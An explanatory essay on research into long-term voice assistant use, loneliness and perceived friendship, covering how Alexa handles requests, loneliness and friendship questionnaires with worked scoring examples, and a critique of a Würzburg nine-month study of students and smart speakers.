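# Long-Term Voice Assistant Use, Loneliness and Seeing the Device as a Friend

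## Voice assistants, loneliness and attachment to devices

A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa or Google Assistant, is software that answers spoken requests with speech. Many households use one through a smart speaker, which is a loudspeaker with a built-in voice assistant. A smart display adds a screen. The first smart speaker went on general sale in November 2014. *'Alexa, what do you mean to me?'* (Griffin and Powell, 2025), a review of research on people's relationships with these devices, cites worldwide sales of more than 205 million by 2020. It also cites surveys that found a smart speaker in over 65% of American homes and half of British ones.

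Manufacturers designed smart speakers for practical jobs such as alarms, reminders and music. Some owners also greet the device, thank it, or describe it as company. Relational use means talking to the device socially rather than giving it tasks. Griffin and Powell found only occasional reports of real attachment, but they point out that even a small percentage of owners may be a lot of people. Some of those owners live alone, and some say the device makes them feel less lonely. It is hard to establish whether it does, partly because of how the devices work and partly because loneliness is easy to confuse with other things.

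### One request, from wake word to log

Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018) traces one question, "Alexa, what is the weather in Menlo Park", through the system as it worked at the time. The Echo, Amazon's smart speaker, constantly listens for the acoustic pattern of its wake word, here "Alexa". It holds a short stretch of audio in temporary memory, which it continually overwrites. When the software detects a match, a light ring turns blue and the Echo starts streaming audio to Amazon's servers, including a fraction of a second from before the wake word. The servers check for the wake word again, using more computing power, and stop processing the audio if they cannot confirm it.

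Speech recognition software then turns the audio into text. It produces several candidate sentences, including "watt is the weather in menlo park", and gives each a confidence score. The system uses the sentence with the highest score. A second program assigns that sentence to an intent, a category of request that the system can handle, in this case Weather. It also identifies "Menlo Park" as a place and converts it into a location code. The request then goes to a skill, Amazon's name for a function that handles one kind of request. The weather skill fetches the forecast and writes a reply, which text-to-speech software turns into audio for the Echo to play. With many skills, the exchange ends after this reply.

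A command-based assistant matches requests to a fixed set of functions and holds little conversation. It handles social remarks the same way, so it can give a fitting reply to "good morning" only if a developer has prepared one. Thanking it also takes some effort, because the owner has to say "Alexa" again before the system will process a "thank you". The exception is when the owner has switched on Follow-Up Mode, which accepts further requests without a new wake word.

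Amazon stores a recording and a text transcript of each Alexa request, according to its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. Owners can review both, along with Alexa's responses. They can also have Amazon delete these records after 3 or 18 months, or choose not to have recordings saved, in which case Amazon keeps the transcripts for 30 days.

Researchers value these logs because they record what people did, while questionnaires depend on what people remember and are willing to report. *Long-Term Effects of Perceived Friendship with Intelligent Voice Assistants* (Wienrich et al., 2023) had students register their devices under anonymous e-mail addresses, which allowed the team to link the logs to each student's survey answers. Logs also have gaps, since the students had to confirm that nobody else's voice was in the recordings, and no log measures how lonely a person felt when making a request.

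### From commands to conversation

Nearly all the long-term research concerns command-based assistants, which Amazon and Google are replacing. Griffin and Powell ended their literature search on 2 February 2024, with 30 papers that met their criteria. None of those papers could have covered the replacements. Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025, and Google scheduled early access to Gemini for Home for October of that year.

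Both are generative voice assistants. They can hold open-ended conversations because they run on large language models, which are programs that have learned to produce language from vast amounts of text. Amazon's account of the technology behind Alexa+ describes a routing system that sends each request to whichever of several language models suits it best. The models can also use outside services, several in a row if necessary. For example, a user can ask the assistant to make a lunch reservation and message a friend about it. The older system's skills and smart-home controls remain, but users no longer have to phrase their requests to fit them.

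Google has made a similar change. It conceded that its earlier smart-home products had felt "transactional, not conversational" (Google, 2025). In *Gemini for Home*, Kattukaran (2025), the head of Google's home products, promised to replace "rigid commands" and described Gemini Live, a mode for longer talk. After saying "Hey Google, let's chat", a user can speak, listen and interrupt without repeating the wake phrase.

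Some of the new features are directly relevant to whether users see the assistant as a friend. Alexa+ stores facts that users ask it to keep, such as a daughter's diet or a family recipe, and draws on them later. Users can choose among four personality styles, including "Sweet" and "Sassy". According to Amazon's FAQs, the assistant can sound "excited or empathetic" when a favourite team wins or loses. Amazon (2025) likened a conversation with Alexa+ to "engaging with an insightful friend" in its launch announcement. When researchers ask owners whether the device is like a friend, the owners may already have seen that comparison in the advertising.

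The changeover was well advanced but incomplete by late 2026. By July, Amazon had opened Alexa+ to all customers in the United States and Canada, with early access in Brazil, Mexico and six European countries. Japan followed on 29 October (ケータイ Watch, *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始*, 2026). Older devices that cannot run Alexa+ keep the original Alexa. Google will retire Google Assistant on home devices on 2 August 2027, according to *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays in August* (Schenck, 2026). Households with Google speakers will still differ after that, because Gemini Live, the mode closest to real conversation, is only for paying subscribers on these devices (Diaz, *Got ideas?*, 2026).

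People do seem to talk more to the newer assistants. Amazon (2026) reported that "hundreds of millions" of customers were using the new Alexa and talking to it two to three times more than before. Amazon did not say how much of the extra talk was social, and people may simply be asking more practical questions, such as what to make for dinner. Joining Alexa+ also switches on Follow-Up Mode automatically, which makes it easier to keep talking after the first request.

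### Being alone and feeling lonely

Loneliness is the distressing feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. Social isolation means having few contacts with other people, whether or not one feels lonely. The World Health Organization (WHO) makes the same distinction in *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025). It estimates that loneliness affects 1 in 6 people worldwide and isolation affects up to 1 in 3 older adults.

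A retired man who lives alone, speaks to a neighbour once a week and likes it that way is isolated but not lonely. WHO's *From loneliness to social connection* (2025) describes the reverse case, a person who has friends and may be surrounded by people but does not feel understood or supported. Studies have found only weak to moderate correlations between isolation and loneliness, according to the literature review in *How do social networks, perception of social isolation, and loneliness affect depressive symptoms among Japanese adults?* A researcher therefore cannot tell whether smart speaker owners are lonely just by counting how many of them live alone.

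The sociologist Robert Weiss distinguished emotional loneliness, which is missing a close bond, from social loneliness, which is missing a wider circle of people. *An exploratory psychometric network analysis of loneliness scales* explains that Weiss thought the two came from lacking different relationships. Partners, parents and children protect against emotional loneliness, and friends and workmates against social loneliness. A widow with a busy social life may still be emotionally lonely, while a couple who have just moved to a town where they know nobody may be socially lonely.

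The distinction matters because a smart speaker could reduce loneliness in at least two ways. The assistant might provide company, or the speaker might make it easier to reach other people. Many models can place calls by voice, which is useful to somebody who struggles with a phone's small screen. If an older woman feels less lonely three months after her family installs a smart speaker, researchers can't tell from her score on a loneliness questionnaire whether she has grown fond of Alexa or has been calling her sister.

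### Why people thank a machine

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. People do it with pets, cars and clouds, but more in some situations than others, and according to one theory they do it more when they are short of human company. Smart speakers have design features that encourage it, and Griffin and Powell list the name, the human-like voice, the gendered persona and the jokes. Owners often refer to Alexa as "she", and Amazon does the same in its announcement of Alexa+.

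People can behave socially towards a machine without believing it is a person. In the 1990s the communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people apply social rules to computers automatically. When a machine gives enough social cues, people fall back on lifelong habits from dealing with other people, such as politeness. A 1994 paper by Nass and two colleagues named the idea "computers are social actors". Griffin and Powell argue that smart speakers meet both of its conditions because they present enough social cues and are themselves the source of what they say, whereas a telephone only carries another person's words. The reviewers cite 2019 work by Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar on owners who said "thank you" or "good morning" to their speakers while knowing they had no need to.

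Politeness is weak evidence of friendship, because an owner who thanks Alexa every morning may feel warmly towards it or may simply have been brought up to say thank you. Asking users directly can understate friendship. Wienrich and colleagues point to earlier findings that people often deny giving machines a social role when a researcher asks them outright. Many researchers therefore use questionnaires to measure perceived friendship, which is how far a user credits the device with the qualities of a friend.

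When owners do become attached to a device, the attachment is usually called a parasocial relationship, a one-sided bond with a media figure or device that cannot return it. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956 to describe television viewers who felt they knew the personalities on the screen. The feeling can be strong and satisfying even though the presenter doesn't know the viewer exists. Griffin and Powell extend the term to smart speakers because some owners report friendship and even love for an assistant that cannot start a conversation or express emotions, wants or thoughts.

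Part of that reasoning is already out of date. Older devices stayed silent until spoken to, which gave their owners an everyday reminder that the bond was one-sided. That reminder is now weaker. Alexa+ can suggest, unprompted, that a user leave early because of heavy traffic, and it can adopt a sympathetic tone, so exchanges with it look less one-sided than those with the assistants in the 30 papers. "Parasocial" still seems a reasonable word for the bond, because a sympathetic tone is no evidence of concern for the user.

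### How researchers study change over time

Some of the best-known descriptions of companionship with smart speakers come from studies that collected data from each participant only once. Among the papers Griffin and Powell reviewed, Brause and Blank interviewed 12 technically proficient users, and Cao, Hu and Xu gave an online questionnaire to 551 smart speaker users in China. Such studies can show that some people call the device a companion, but not whether the feeling grew with use or whether the person was less lonely before buying the speaker. Researchers have used three designs to study these questions.

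A before-and-after study measures one group before and after it receives a device, with no comparison group, so it can show that loneliness fell but not that the device was the reason. Loneliness may have fallen because the season changed or because participants enjoyed the researchers' visits. People with extreme scores also tend to score nearer the average when measured again, which is called regression to the mean. If a project recruits people because they are very lonely, some of them will have joined during an unusually bad month, and their scores would probably have improved without the device.

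In a repeated survey, researchers ask the same users the same questions several times, sometimes alongside device logs, as Wienrich and colleagues did. This can show whether perceived friendship rises or fades over months, and whether lonelier users report more of it. It is much less able to show causes. If lonely users feel closer to the device, loneliness may have drawn them to it, or something else, such as living alone, may have led to both the loneliness and the closeness.

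A randomised trial assigns people by chance either to receive a device or to join a comparison group. Chance tends to spread other differences evenly between the groups, so a clear gap at the end can count as an effect of the device. If loneliness scores fall by 5 points among people who received a speaker and by 4 points among those who did not, the estimated effect of the speaker is 1 point. A before-and-after study of the first group alone would have shown an improvement of 5 points. Participants know whether they have been given a smart speaker, and those who expect it to cheer them up may answer accordingly. Drug trials can avoid this problem by using a dummy pill. The result also depends on what the comparison group receives, so a speaker may look more effective when compared with nothing than with a weekly phone call from a volunteer.

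Long-term research on voice assistants needs to establish whether users come to see the device as a friend, whether those who do are lonelier than other users, and whether using the device changes how lonely people are. A good repeated survey can largely answer the first two questions, but the third requires a comparison group.

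## How loneliness and friendship with a device are measured

Researchers measure loneliness by asking people to rate statements about their feelings and relationships, then combining the ratings into a score. Studies of voice assistants mostly use the UCLA Loneliness Scale or the De Jong Gierveld scale. Both exist in several versions, so two studies that name the same scale may have used different statements.

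### The UCLA scale and its short forms

The psychologist Daniel Russell published the third version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale in 1996. SPARQtools' *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* lists its 20 questions, which all begin "How often do you feel". Respondents answer from 1 (never) to 4 (always). Eleven questions concern loneliness, such as feeling left out, and nine concern connection, such as feeling part of a group of friends. Researchers subtract each answer to the connection questions from 5, so that a higher number always means more loneliness. They then add up all 20 numbers for a total between 20 and 80.

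Margaret, a hypothetical 79-year-old widow who lives alone, answers "sometimes" (3) to six of the loneliness questions: lacking companionship, feeling alone, no longer being close to anyone, feeling left out, feeling isolated, and feeling that nobody knows her well. She answers "rarely" (2) to the other five, for a subtotal of 18 + 10 = 28 points. Answers to the nine connection questions are subtracted from 5. She rarely feels part of a group of friends, understood, or able to find companionship when she wants it, so these three answers score 5 − 2 = 3 points each, or 9 in all. She answers "sometimes" to the other six, which score 5 − 3 = 2 points each, or 12 in all. Her total is 28 + 9 + 12 = 49.

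Chen and Spaulding (2025), in *The Impact of AI-Powered Alexa Assistant on Loneliness in Homebound Older Adults*, may have reverse-scored a question that should not be reversed. They say they used Version 3 with 105 people in Kansas, but they list item 4 among the reversed items. That item needs reversing in the 1980 version, where it is "I do not feel alone", but not in Version 3, where it is "How often do you feel alone?" If they did reverse it, anyone who came to feel less alone would have scored as lonelier on that item. Because the scale has 20 items, this would have hidden only about one point of the improvement they reported.

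UCLA provides an eight-item form, with scoring rules, that takes its statements from the 1980 version. The score is the average of the eight answers, from 1 to 4, after two of them are reversed. Margaret has already answered questions that correspond to seven of the statements. If she answers "rarely" to the eighth, "I am unhappy being so withdrawn", her eight numbers add up to 20 and her score is 2.5.

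Even eight items can be too many for a telephone survey. Hughes, Waite and colleagues (2004) kept only three in *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys*: lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. In test interviews, people had trouble remembering four possible answers, so the team offered three: hardly ever (1), some of the time (2) and often (3). Totals range from 3 to 9, so someone who answers "some of the time" to each question scores 6.

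### The De Jong Gierveld scale

Jenny de Jong Gierveld, a Dutch sociologist, developed her loneliness scale from accounts that 114 lonely people had written about their experiences. The scale now has an 11-item form and a six-item form. Three of the six items concern emotional loneliness: a general sense of emptiness, missing having people around, and often feeling rejected. The other three concern social loneliness: having plenty of people to rely on, many people to trust completely, and enough people to feel close to. Researchers can therefore score the two kinds separately.

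Respondents answer "yes", "more or less" or "no". The key in USC's *De Jong Gierveld Loneliness Scale* (2019) always gives "more or less" 1 point, the same as a clearly lonely answer. Margaret feels a general emptiness "more or less" (1), misses having people around (1) and does not often feel rejected (0). She has plenty of people to rely on (0), but answers "more or less" on trusting many people completely (1) and on having enough people she feels close to (1). She scores 4 out of 6, with 2 points for each kind of loneliness.

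In the VU Amsterdam manual for the scale, de Jong Gierveld and Theo van Tilburg class a score of 0 or 1 as not lonely, 2 to 4 as moderately lonely and 5 or 6 as severely lonely. They developed these cut-offs from interviews with adults aged 55 and over and warn that the cut-offs may not suit other study designs or samples. Wienrich and colleagues at the University of Würzburg, who followed students for nine months, used the six items but had students rate each one from 1 to 7, so the manual's categories can't be applied to those students.

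### Why averages from different versions do not compare

Margaret's feelings are the same throughout this table, and only the questionnaire changes. The last column rescales the scores so that the lowest possible score is 0 and the highest is 100.

| Questionnaire | Possible scores | Margaret's score | Rescaled to 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, 20 items | 20–80 | 49 | 48 |
| UCLA, 8 items, averaged | 1–4 | 2.5 | 50 |
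| Three items, three possible answers | 3–9 | 6 | 50 |
| Three items, four possible answers | 3–12 | 9 | 67 |
| De Jong Gierveld, 6 items | 0–6 | 4 | 67 |

Rescaling helps but does not remove the differences. "Some of the time" is the middle of three answers and "sometimes" is the third of four, so adding one possible answer raises Margaret's score from 50 to 67. Her De Jong Gierveld score is high because each "more or less" answer counts as a full point.

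Published averages also differ with the number of answer choices. Hughes and colleagues found a mean of 3.89 on the three loneliness items among 2,182 Americans who chose from three answers, and 6.1 among 229 people in the Chicago area who chose from four. The samples differed, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in loneliness. But someone who assumed both means came from the same scale would conclude that the Chicago group was far lonelier.

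Two eight-item UCLA scales may also differ. Jones, Hanus and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults*, gave Amazon Echo speakers to 16 people aged 77 to 96 and measured their loneliness with eight UCLA items. Participants rated how much they agreed with each item from 1 to 5, rather than how often they felt that way. One item, "I am no longer close to anyone", is not in the standard eight. The paper also describes that item as reverse coded, which would be a mistake because agreeing with it is a sign of loneliness, though this may only be an error in the write-up. *The impact of loneliness and social adaptation on depressive symptoms* used a different set of eight items, including one about frequently feeling alone.

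A more serious problem is that the long and short forms may measure different things. In *Reclassifying the UCLA 'Loneliness' Scales*, Maher, Dragostinov and colleagues analysed answers to the 1980 version from 21,589 people in a British survey. They argue that this version mixes the feeling of loneliness with judgements about one's social network, such as having people to turn to. The three items from Hughes and colleagues cover only the feeling. Those three items accounted for 71% of the variation in full-scale scores, while the standard eight items accounted for 88%.

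The team then asked 352 people, in pairs who knew each other, to rate themselves and their partners. Instead of all 20 UCLA items, the pairs completed a three-item stand-in that the team had chosen to track the full scale closely. Combining both sets of ratings let the team correct for careless answers and each rater's bias. After that correction, the three-item score correlated almost perfectly (0.97) with the statement "I often feel lonely". The three-item measure was related about as strongly to social support as to loneliness. Because the pairs did not complete the full scale, the evidence about it is indirect, but it fits the wording of the questions.

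If a smart speaker eases the feeling of loneliness but leaves its owner with the same friends, the three-item scale should show a larger improvement than the 20-item scale. Researchers who pool trials usually divide each result by the spread of scores in that trial. This adjusts for the scales' different ranges but not for their different content.

Loneliness scores can also depend on whether people answer by post, by telephone or face to face. The VU Amsterdam manual cites a Dutch comparison in which people averaged 3.4 on the 11-item scale by post, 2.7 by telephone and 2.6 face to face. The method explained only 1.4% of the variation between people, and an earlier analysis had found no such pattern. Still, if a team sends the first questionnaire by post and gives the second during a home visit, it may mistake the effect of changing methods for a change in loneliness.

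### Cronbach's alpha

Most papers report Cronbach's alpha, a figure for how consistently the items in a questionnaire go together. If several items measure the same thing, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the rest. For a questionnaire with k items:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it grows as scores spread out. When items rise and fall together, the totals spread out much more than the separate items do, and alpha approaches 1. When the items are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0.

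Suppose four people answer the three-item loneliness scale:

| | Lacks companionship | Left out | Isolated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Bob | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Carla | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Dev | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Every answer lies 1 point from its item's mean of 2, so each item has a variance of 1 and the three variances sum to 3. The totals have a mean of 6, and their squared distances from that mean are 9, 1, 1 and 9, so their variance is 5. Alpha is therefore 3/2 × (1 − 3/5) = 0.6. If Bob and Carla swapped their answers about isolation, the totals would be 3, 3, 9 and 9, with a variance of 9, and alpha would be 1.

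Researchers commonly treat an alpha of 0.7 as acceptable. The three-item scale reached 0.72 in both of Hughes and colleagues' samples. *Estimating the prevalence of social and emotional loneliness across the adult lifespan* cites values of 0.70 to 0.76 for the six-item De Jong Gierveld scale. The eight items that Jones and colleagues used had an alpha of 0.77 at the start and 0.67 four weeks later, but a sample of 16 people is too small to read much into the difference.

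A high alpha doesn't establish that the items measure loneliness, since answers to three questions about back pain would also correlate with each other. It also doesn't show that people would give the same answers again. When Maher and colleagues repeated the three-item scale after 10 to 14 days, the scores correlated at 0.72 with the first set. Scores evidently change even when nobody has been given a smart speaker, so regression to the mean is possible.

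### Questionnaires about friendship

Researchers have no standard questionnaire for friendship with a voice assistant, so they adapt ones made for other purposes. Wienrich and colleagues used several, and their figures show that these measures are uneven.

| What the students rated | Possible answers | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Five roles of the assistant | 1–7 | 0.052 |
| Friendship, six subscales | 1–6 | 0.67–0.83 |
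| Closeness, shown as overlapping circles | One picture | 0.93 |
| Parasocial interaction, 14 subscales | 1–5 | 0.69–0.88 |
| Empathy with the assistant | 0–4 | 0.86 |
| Sense of another person in the room | −3 to +3 | 0.73 |
| Liking for the assistant | −3 to +3 | 0.52 |
| Their own loneliness, six items | 1–7 | 0.76 |

The role ratings are the most direct measure. Students rated how well each of five descriptions fitted their assistant: information source, entertainment provider, administrative assistant, companion and friend. The scale's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, is reported as 0.052. This looks like a misprint for a larger number, but the PDF and web versions give the same figure, and the authors acknowledge that the scale's consistency is low.

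There is little reason to expect these five ratings to correlate. A student who uses Alexa to look up facts and finds the idea of befriending it absurd could accurately rate it 7 as an information source and 1 as a friend. Alpha suits items that are meant to measure one thing, so a low value is partly expected here. The ratings could still be unreliable, because each role depends on a single answer and alpha doesn't measure whether a student would give the same answer a week later. It would be more useful to know how closely the "companion" and "friend" ratings agree, since those two should correlate.

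The team adapted the Intimate Friendship Scale, which the psychologist Ruth Sharabany designed for friendships between people. It has 32 items in eight subscales, and respondents answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The team left out items that differed too much from the original once reworded for an assistant. This removed the entire common activities and imposition subscales (imposition is roughly how freely friends ask things of each other), along with six items from other subscales. The remaining subscales were frankness and spontaneity, sensitivity and knowing, attachment, exclusiveness, giving and sharing, and trust and loyalty.

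The adapted scale leaves out doing things together, which is a large part of most friendships, so a score of 3 for Alexa doesn't mean the same as a score of 3 for a human friend. The paper gives alphas for the two discarded subscales (0.63 for common activities and 0.70 for imposition), so it may have calculated the figures for the remaining subscales before the team dropped items.

The Inclusion of Other in the Self measure shows pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees, with one circle standing for the respondent and the other for the assistant. The respondent picks the pair that best matches the relationship. The measure is quick and does not depend on words such as "friend" or "attached". The alpha of 0.93 is puzzling, however, because choosing a picture answers only one item, and the formula for alpha then divides by zero. The figure may come from repeated answers or from earlier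 research.

Parasocial interaction scales come from research on audiences. The version in the Würzburg study has 14 subscales of four items each, grouped into thoughts, feelings and behaviour towards the assistant. Its subscales for feelings include antipathy as well as sympathy. A student whose feelings score rises may be growing fond of the assistant or more annoyed with it, so the combined score is a poor measure of friendship unless the researchers also report the subscale scores.

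### Is the friendship scale "implicit"?

Wienrich and colleagues call the role ratings "explicit" and the friendship scale "implicit". The average rating for "friend" was 1.20 out of 7, while the average on the friendship scale was 2.26 out of 6. They conclude that users see assistants as friends "far more than they admit or are aware of".

"Indirect" would be a better word than "implicit" for the friendship scale. Psychologists usually reserve "implicit" for methods that infer an attitude without asking about it, for example from how fast people sort words. The friendship scale is an ordinary questionnaire on which students chose how far to agree with statements they knew were about their assistant. It avoids asking whether the assistant is a friend, which may well reduce embarrassment, but a student who wants to deny any attachment can do so on either questionnaire.

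The comparison of averages is also weak because it sets a 7-point rating of one word against a 6-point scale made up of many statements, the same mistake as comparing two versions of the UCLA scale. Even on the friendship scale, the average student was on the "disagree" side of the 3.5 midpoint. Some agreement may also have nothing to do with friendship. A student could give an assistant a fair score for trust because its alarm always goes off on time. The gap between the two averages could reflect hidden feelings of friendship, but it would also appear if students saw the assistant as a dependable gadget.

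The friendship scale is still useful in practice. Nearly all the students rejected the word "friend", so their answers to that question barely differ, while their scores on the scale vary more. Researchers can therefore use the scale to examine whether students with higher scores behave differently, as the Würzburg team later did, but a high score doesn't prove that a student had a friendship they were unaware of.

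### Company from a machine on a scale about people

The loneliness scales were designed with relationships between people in mind. Chen and Spaulding suggest that the UCLA scale may therefore miss some of the relief that an AI companion provides. Many of its questions are about having people to talk to, turn to or be understood by. An owner who enjoys Alexa's company all day could truthfully give the same answers to these as before getting the device. All three social items in the short De Jong Gierveld scale have the same limitation.

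Other questions don't specify who or what provides the company. Suppose Margaret gets a smart speaker and counts it as company. Her answers change from "sometimes" to "rarely" on how often she lacks companionship, feels alone and feels isolated, and from "rarely" to "sometimes" on whether she can find companionship when she wants it. Her UCLA total falls from 49 to 45, although she sees nobody new. If her answers about companionship and isolation on the three-item scale also change to "hardly ever", her score there falls from 6 to 4. That drop is a third of the scale's possible range, while the four-point drop on the long scale is only a fifteenth of its range.

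Whether that fall in Margaret's score is an error depends on what the researchers want to know. If they want to measure loneliness as a distressing feeling, and she feels less of it, the lower score is right. If they want to know whether her relationships with people have improved, the lower score is misleading, because the speaker has not improved them. To tell the two apart, researchers could report answers to the questions that mention people separately from the rest, or ask respondents whom or what they were thinking of when they answered. Chen and Spaulding recommend adding interviews in future studies for a similar reason.

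### Counting greetings and thank-yous in the logs

Device logs can show whether people talk to an assistant socially, but someone has to decide what counts. Jones and colleagues had two coders search the commands for remarks that people would normally make to another person. They found 901 over eight weeks and sorted them into four groups:

- greetings, such as "Good morning" or "Alexa, I'm home"
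- comments and questions that address the assistant as "you", such as "Alexa, how old are you?"
- polite requests, such as "Alexa, tell me a joke, please"
- reactions to something Alexa has said, such as "That was fun, thank you"

Participants averaged 18 interactions a day in the first four weeks and 10 a day in the next four. If those averages are per person, the 901 remarks made up about 7% of everything they said to the device. Some of the remarks may not have been spontaneous, because in the first four weeks the researchers required at least five interactions a day and supplied a list of 100 commands to choose from.

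Wienrich and colleagues had 22,436 log entries, too many to code entirely by hand. They read a sample of 2,000, drew up 45 categories of use, and wrote lists of keywords so that a program could sort the rest. For example, the word "light" suggested a request about lamps. They added exceptions for words with several meanings, since "Is it already bright outside?" is not about lamps. They sorted the entries a second time for social remarks, because "Alexa, please play a song" is both a music request and a polite one. They checked a random 1,000 commands and report that the "majority" were in the right category. That is a vague measure of accuracy, and everything else depends on the sorting.

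Both teams checked whether two coders agreed, using Cohen's kappa. Simple percentage agreement is misleading when a category is rare, because two coders who almost never use it will agree most of the time by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark 10 of the same 100 commands as greetings. They agree on 8 greetings and on 88 commands that are not greetings, for an observed agreement of 0.96. If each had picked 10 commands at random, they would have agreed on 82 of the 100 on average (1 greeting and 81 others). Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.78. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

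Jones and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.92 after comparing coders on about a fifth of the social remarks, and Wienrich and colleagues reported 0.95 on a tenth of their sample. Both figures are high, so the coders applied the categories in nearly the same way, but kappa doesn't measure whether the categories capture warmth. The Nebraska team counted "Alexa, that's enough" as a social reaction, though the speaker may only have wanted the device to stop talking. Alexa owners can also set up routines in which a phrase such as "good night" turns off the lights, and in a log that command looks the same as a greeting.

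## A study of students who lived with a voice assistant for nine months

Carolin Wienrich and her colleagues gave students their first smart speaker, let them keep it for nine months and asked them repeatedly what they thought of it. In *Long-Term Effects of Perceived Friendship with Intelligent Voice Assistants on Usage Behavior*, they report that students who saw more of the qualities of a friend in the assistant were also lonelier, and that these students' sense of friendship grew over the winter while the other students' stayed about the same. The link with loneliness is plausible, though it rests on a single measurement. The difference in growth between the two groups may come largely from how the team formed them.

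### Participants, devices and dates

The team enrolled 106 students who said they did not own a smart speaker. It then excluded five who already had a device with a voice assistant, five who took part unreliably and one who left the university. That leaves 95, but the team reports data from 85 and does not account for the other ten. The 85 were aged 17 to 23, and 70 of them were women.

Most of the results come from even fewer people. In February, 73 students completed the friendship questionnaire, and 68 of them had also completed it in November. Loneliness scores are available for 72 students and complete device logs for 48.

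The students received Google Home Mini or Amazon Echo Dot speakers, along with a smart socket or light bulb, and had a week to install everything. For the next four months they could use the speaker however they liked while answering 13 online questionnaires. Starting in March, the team taught the students more about the assistant's functions, asked them to play games with it and had them try a relaxation programme. The students then gave interviews and eventually returned the devices.

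The students kept the speakers for nine months, but the published analysis covers just under four. It stops on 25 February, before the interventions, because the team wanted to study natural use. The comparison of friendship scores covers only the 11 weeks from 26 November to 11 February, and the students had already had about four weeks to get to know the device when that period began.

The paper gives conflicting dates for the winter it analyzes. The text gives October 2021 to February 2022, but the timetable puts the same days a year earlier. Either is possible, because the University of Würzburg lists the funded project as running from 2020 to 2023. The year matters because in the winter of 2020–21 Germany restricted private meetings and most university teaching was online. Students who started university in autumn 2020 may have been lonelier than usual and may have welcomed a talking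 speaker more.

The team describes the work as exploratory and had research questions but no hypotheses. In *Adopting Just Another Digital Assistant or Establishing Social Interactions*, Carolus and Wienrich (2022) set out a general plan to combine questionnaires, device logs and interviews. They presented it in September 2022, after the analysed period had ended, whichever dating is correct, so the plan did not commit the team to particular tests in advance.

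### How k-means sorted the students

To find out whether some students saw the assistant as more of a friend than others, the team used k-means clustering, a method that sorts people into a chosen number of groups so that members of each group have similar scores. Each student had six scores from the adapted friendship questionnaire, one per subscale, all between 1 and 6. With two groups, the method works like this:

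1. The program picks two starting points, each a set of six scores.
2. It assigns every student to the nearer point.
3. It moves each point to the average scores of the students assigned to it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nobody changes group.

"Nearer" means a shorter straight-line distance in six dimensions. The program takes the difference between the student's score and the point's value on each subscale, squares the six differences, adds them up and takes the square root.

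The team applied this to the scores from 11 February. It called the 40 higher-scoring students the "friend cluster" and the other 33 the "non-friend cluster". The table gives each cluster's average scores and the scores of Lena, a hypothetical student.

| Subscale (1–6) | Friend cluster | Non-friend cluster | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankness and spontaneity | 2.84 | 1.64 | 2 |
| Sensitivity and knowing | 2.34 | 1.06 | 2 |
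| Attachment | 3.31 | 1.89 | 3 |
| Exclusiveness | 2.08 | 1.23 | 2 |
| Giving and sharing | 2.94 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Trust and loyalty | 3.62 | 2.00 | 3 |

Lena's distance from the friend cluster's averages is √(0.84² + 0.34² + 0.31² + 0.08² + 0.94² + 0.62²), or about 1.5. Her distance from the non-friend cluster's averages is about 2.0, so she belongs to the friend cluster. Yet all six of her scores are below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, which means that, on average, she disagreed with each kind of statement about friendship with her assistant, though less firmly than the students in the non-friend cluster.

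The real friend cluster was much the same. Its average was above the midpoint only for trust and loyalty, so "higher-scoring cluster" would have been a more accurate name.

K-means also produces two groups whether or not two kinds of people exist. If feelings of friendship vary gradually from none to a little, the method still splits the range in two, and students just either side of the split get different labels despite having similar feelings. The team chose the number of groups using software that applies about 30 criteria. Two groups came out best on ten criteria, three on six, and eight or more on seven. Two was the most common result, though not by much, and most criteria of this type compare groups with each other, so they can't show that a single group would fit best.

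Wienrich and colleagues then tested whether the clusters differed on the six subscales, and they treat the large difference as support for the clusters' validity. But k-means had grouped the students by those same six scores, so a large difference was almost certain. Measures that were not used to form the clusters provide more useful evidence.

### How friendly the friend cluster was

When the team asked directly, students strongly endorsed "information source" (6.06 out of 7) and "entertainment provider" (5.54) as descriptions of their assistant. "Administrative assistant" averaged 3.81, "companion" 1.63 and "friend" 1.20. These averages cover all 73 students, but they limit how high the average ratings of the 40 students in the friend cluster could have been. Even if everyone in the non-friend cluster gave "friend" the lowest possible rating of 1, the friend cluster's average would be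 only about 1.4. The same calculation for "companion" gives at most about 2.2.

In *There is still a lot of future music*, an undated interview with bidt, the Bavarian institute that funded the study, Wienrich said users "often develop an emotional relationship with their voice assistants". Wienrich was referring to research in general. Among these students, such relationships seem to have been rare, or at least very mild.

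The results for the overlapping circles were similar. On a scale where 1 is the least overlap, the friend cluster averaged 1.58 and the non-friend cluster 1.09. The non-friend cluster's average and spread are consistent with 30 students choosing the least overlapping pair of circles and three choosing the next one. The friend cluster felt closer to the assistant, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), but most of its members must also have chosen pictures at or near the bottom of the scale.

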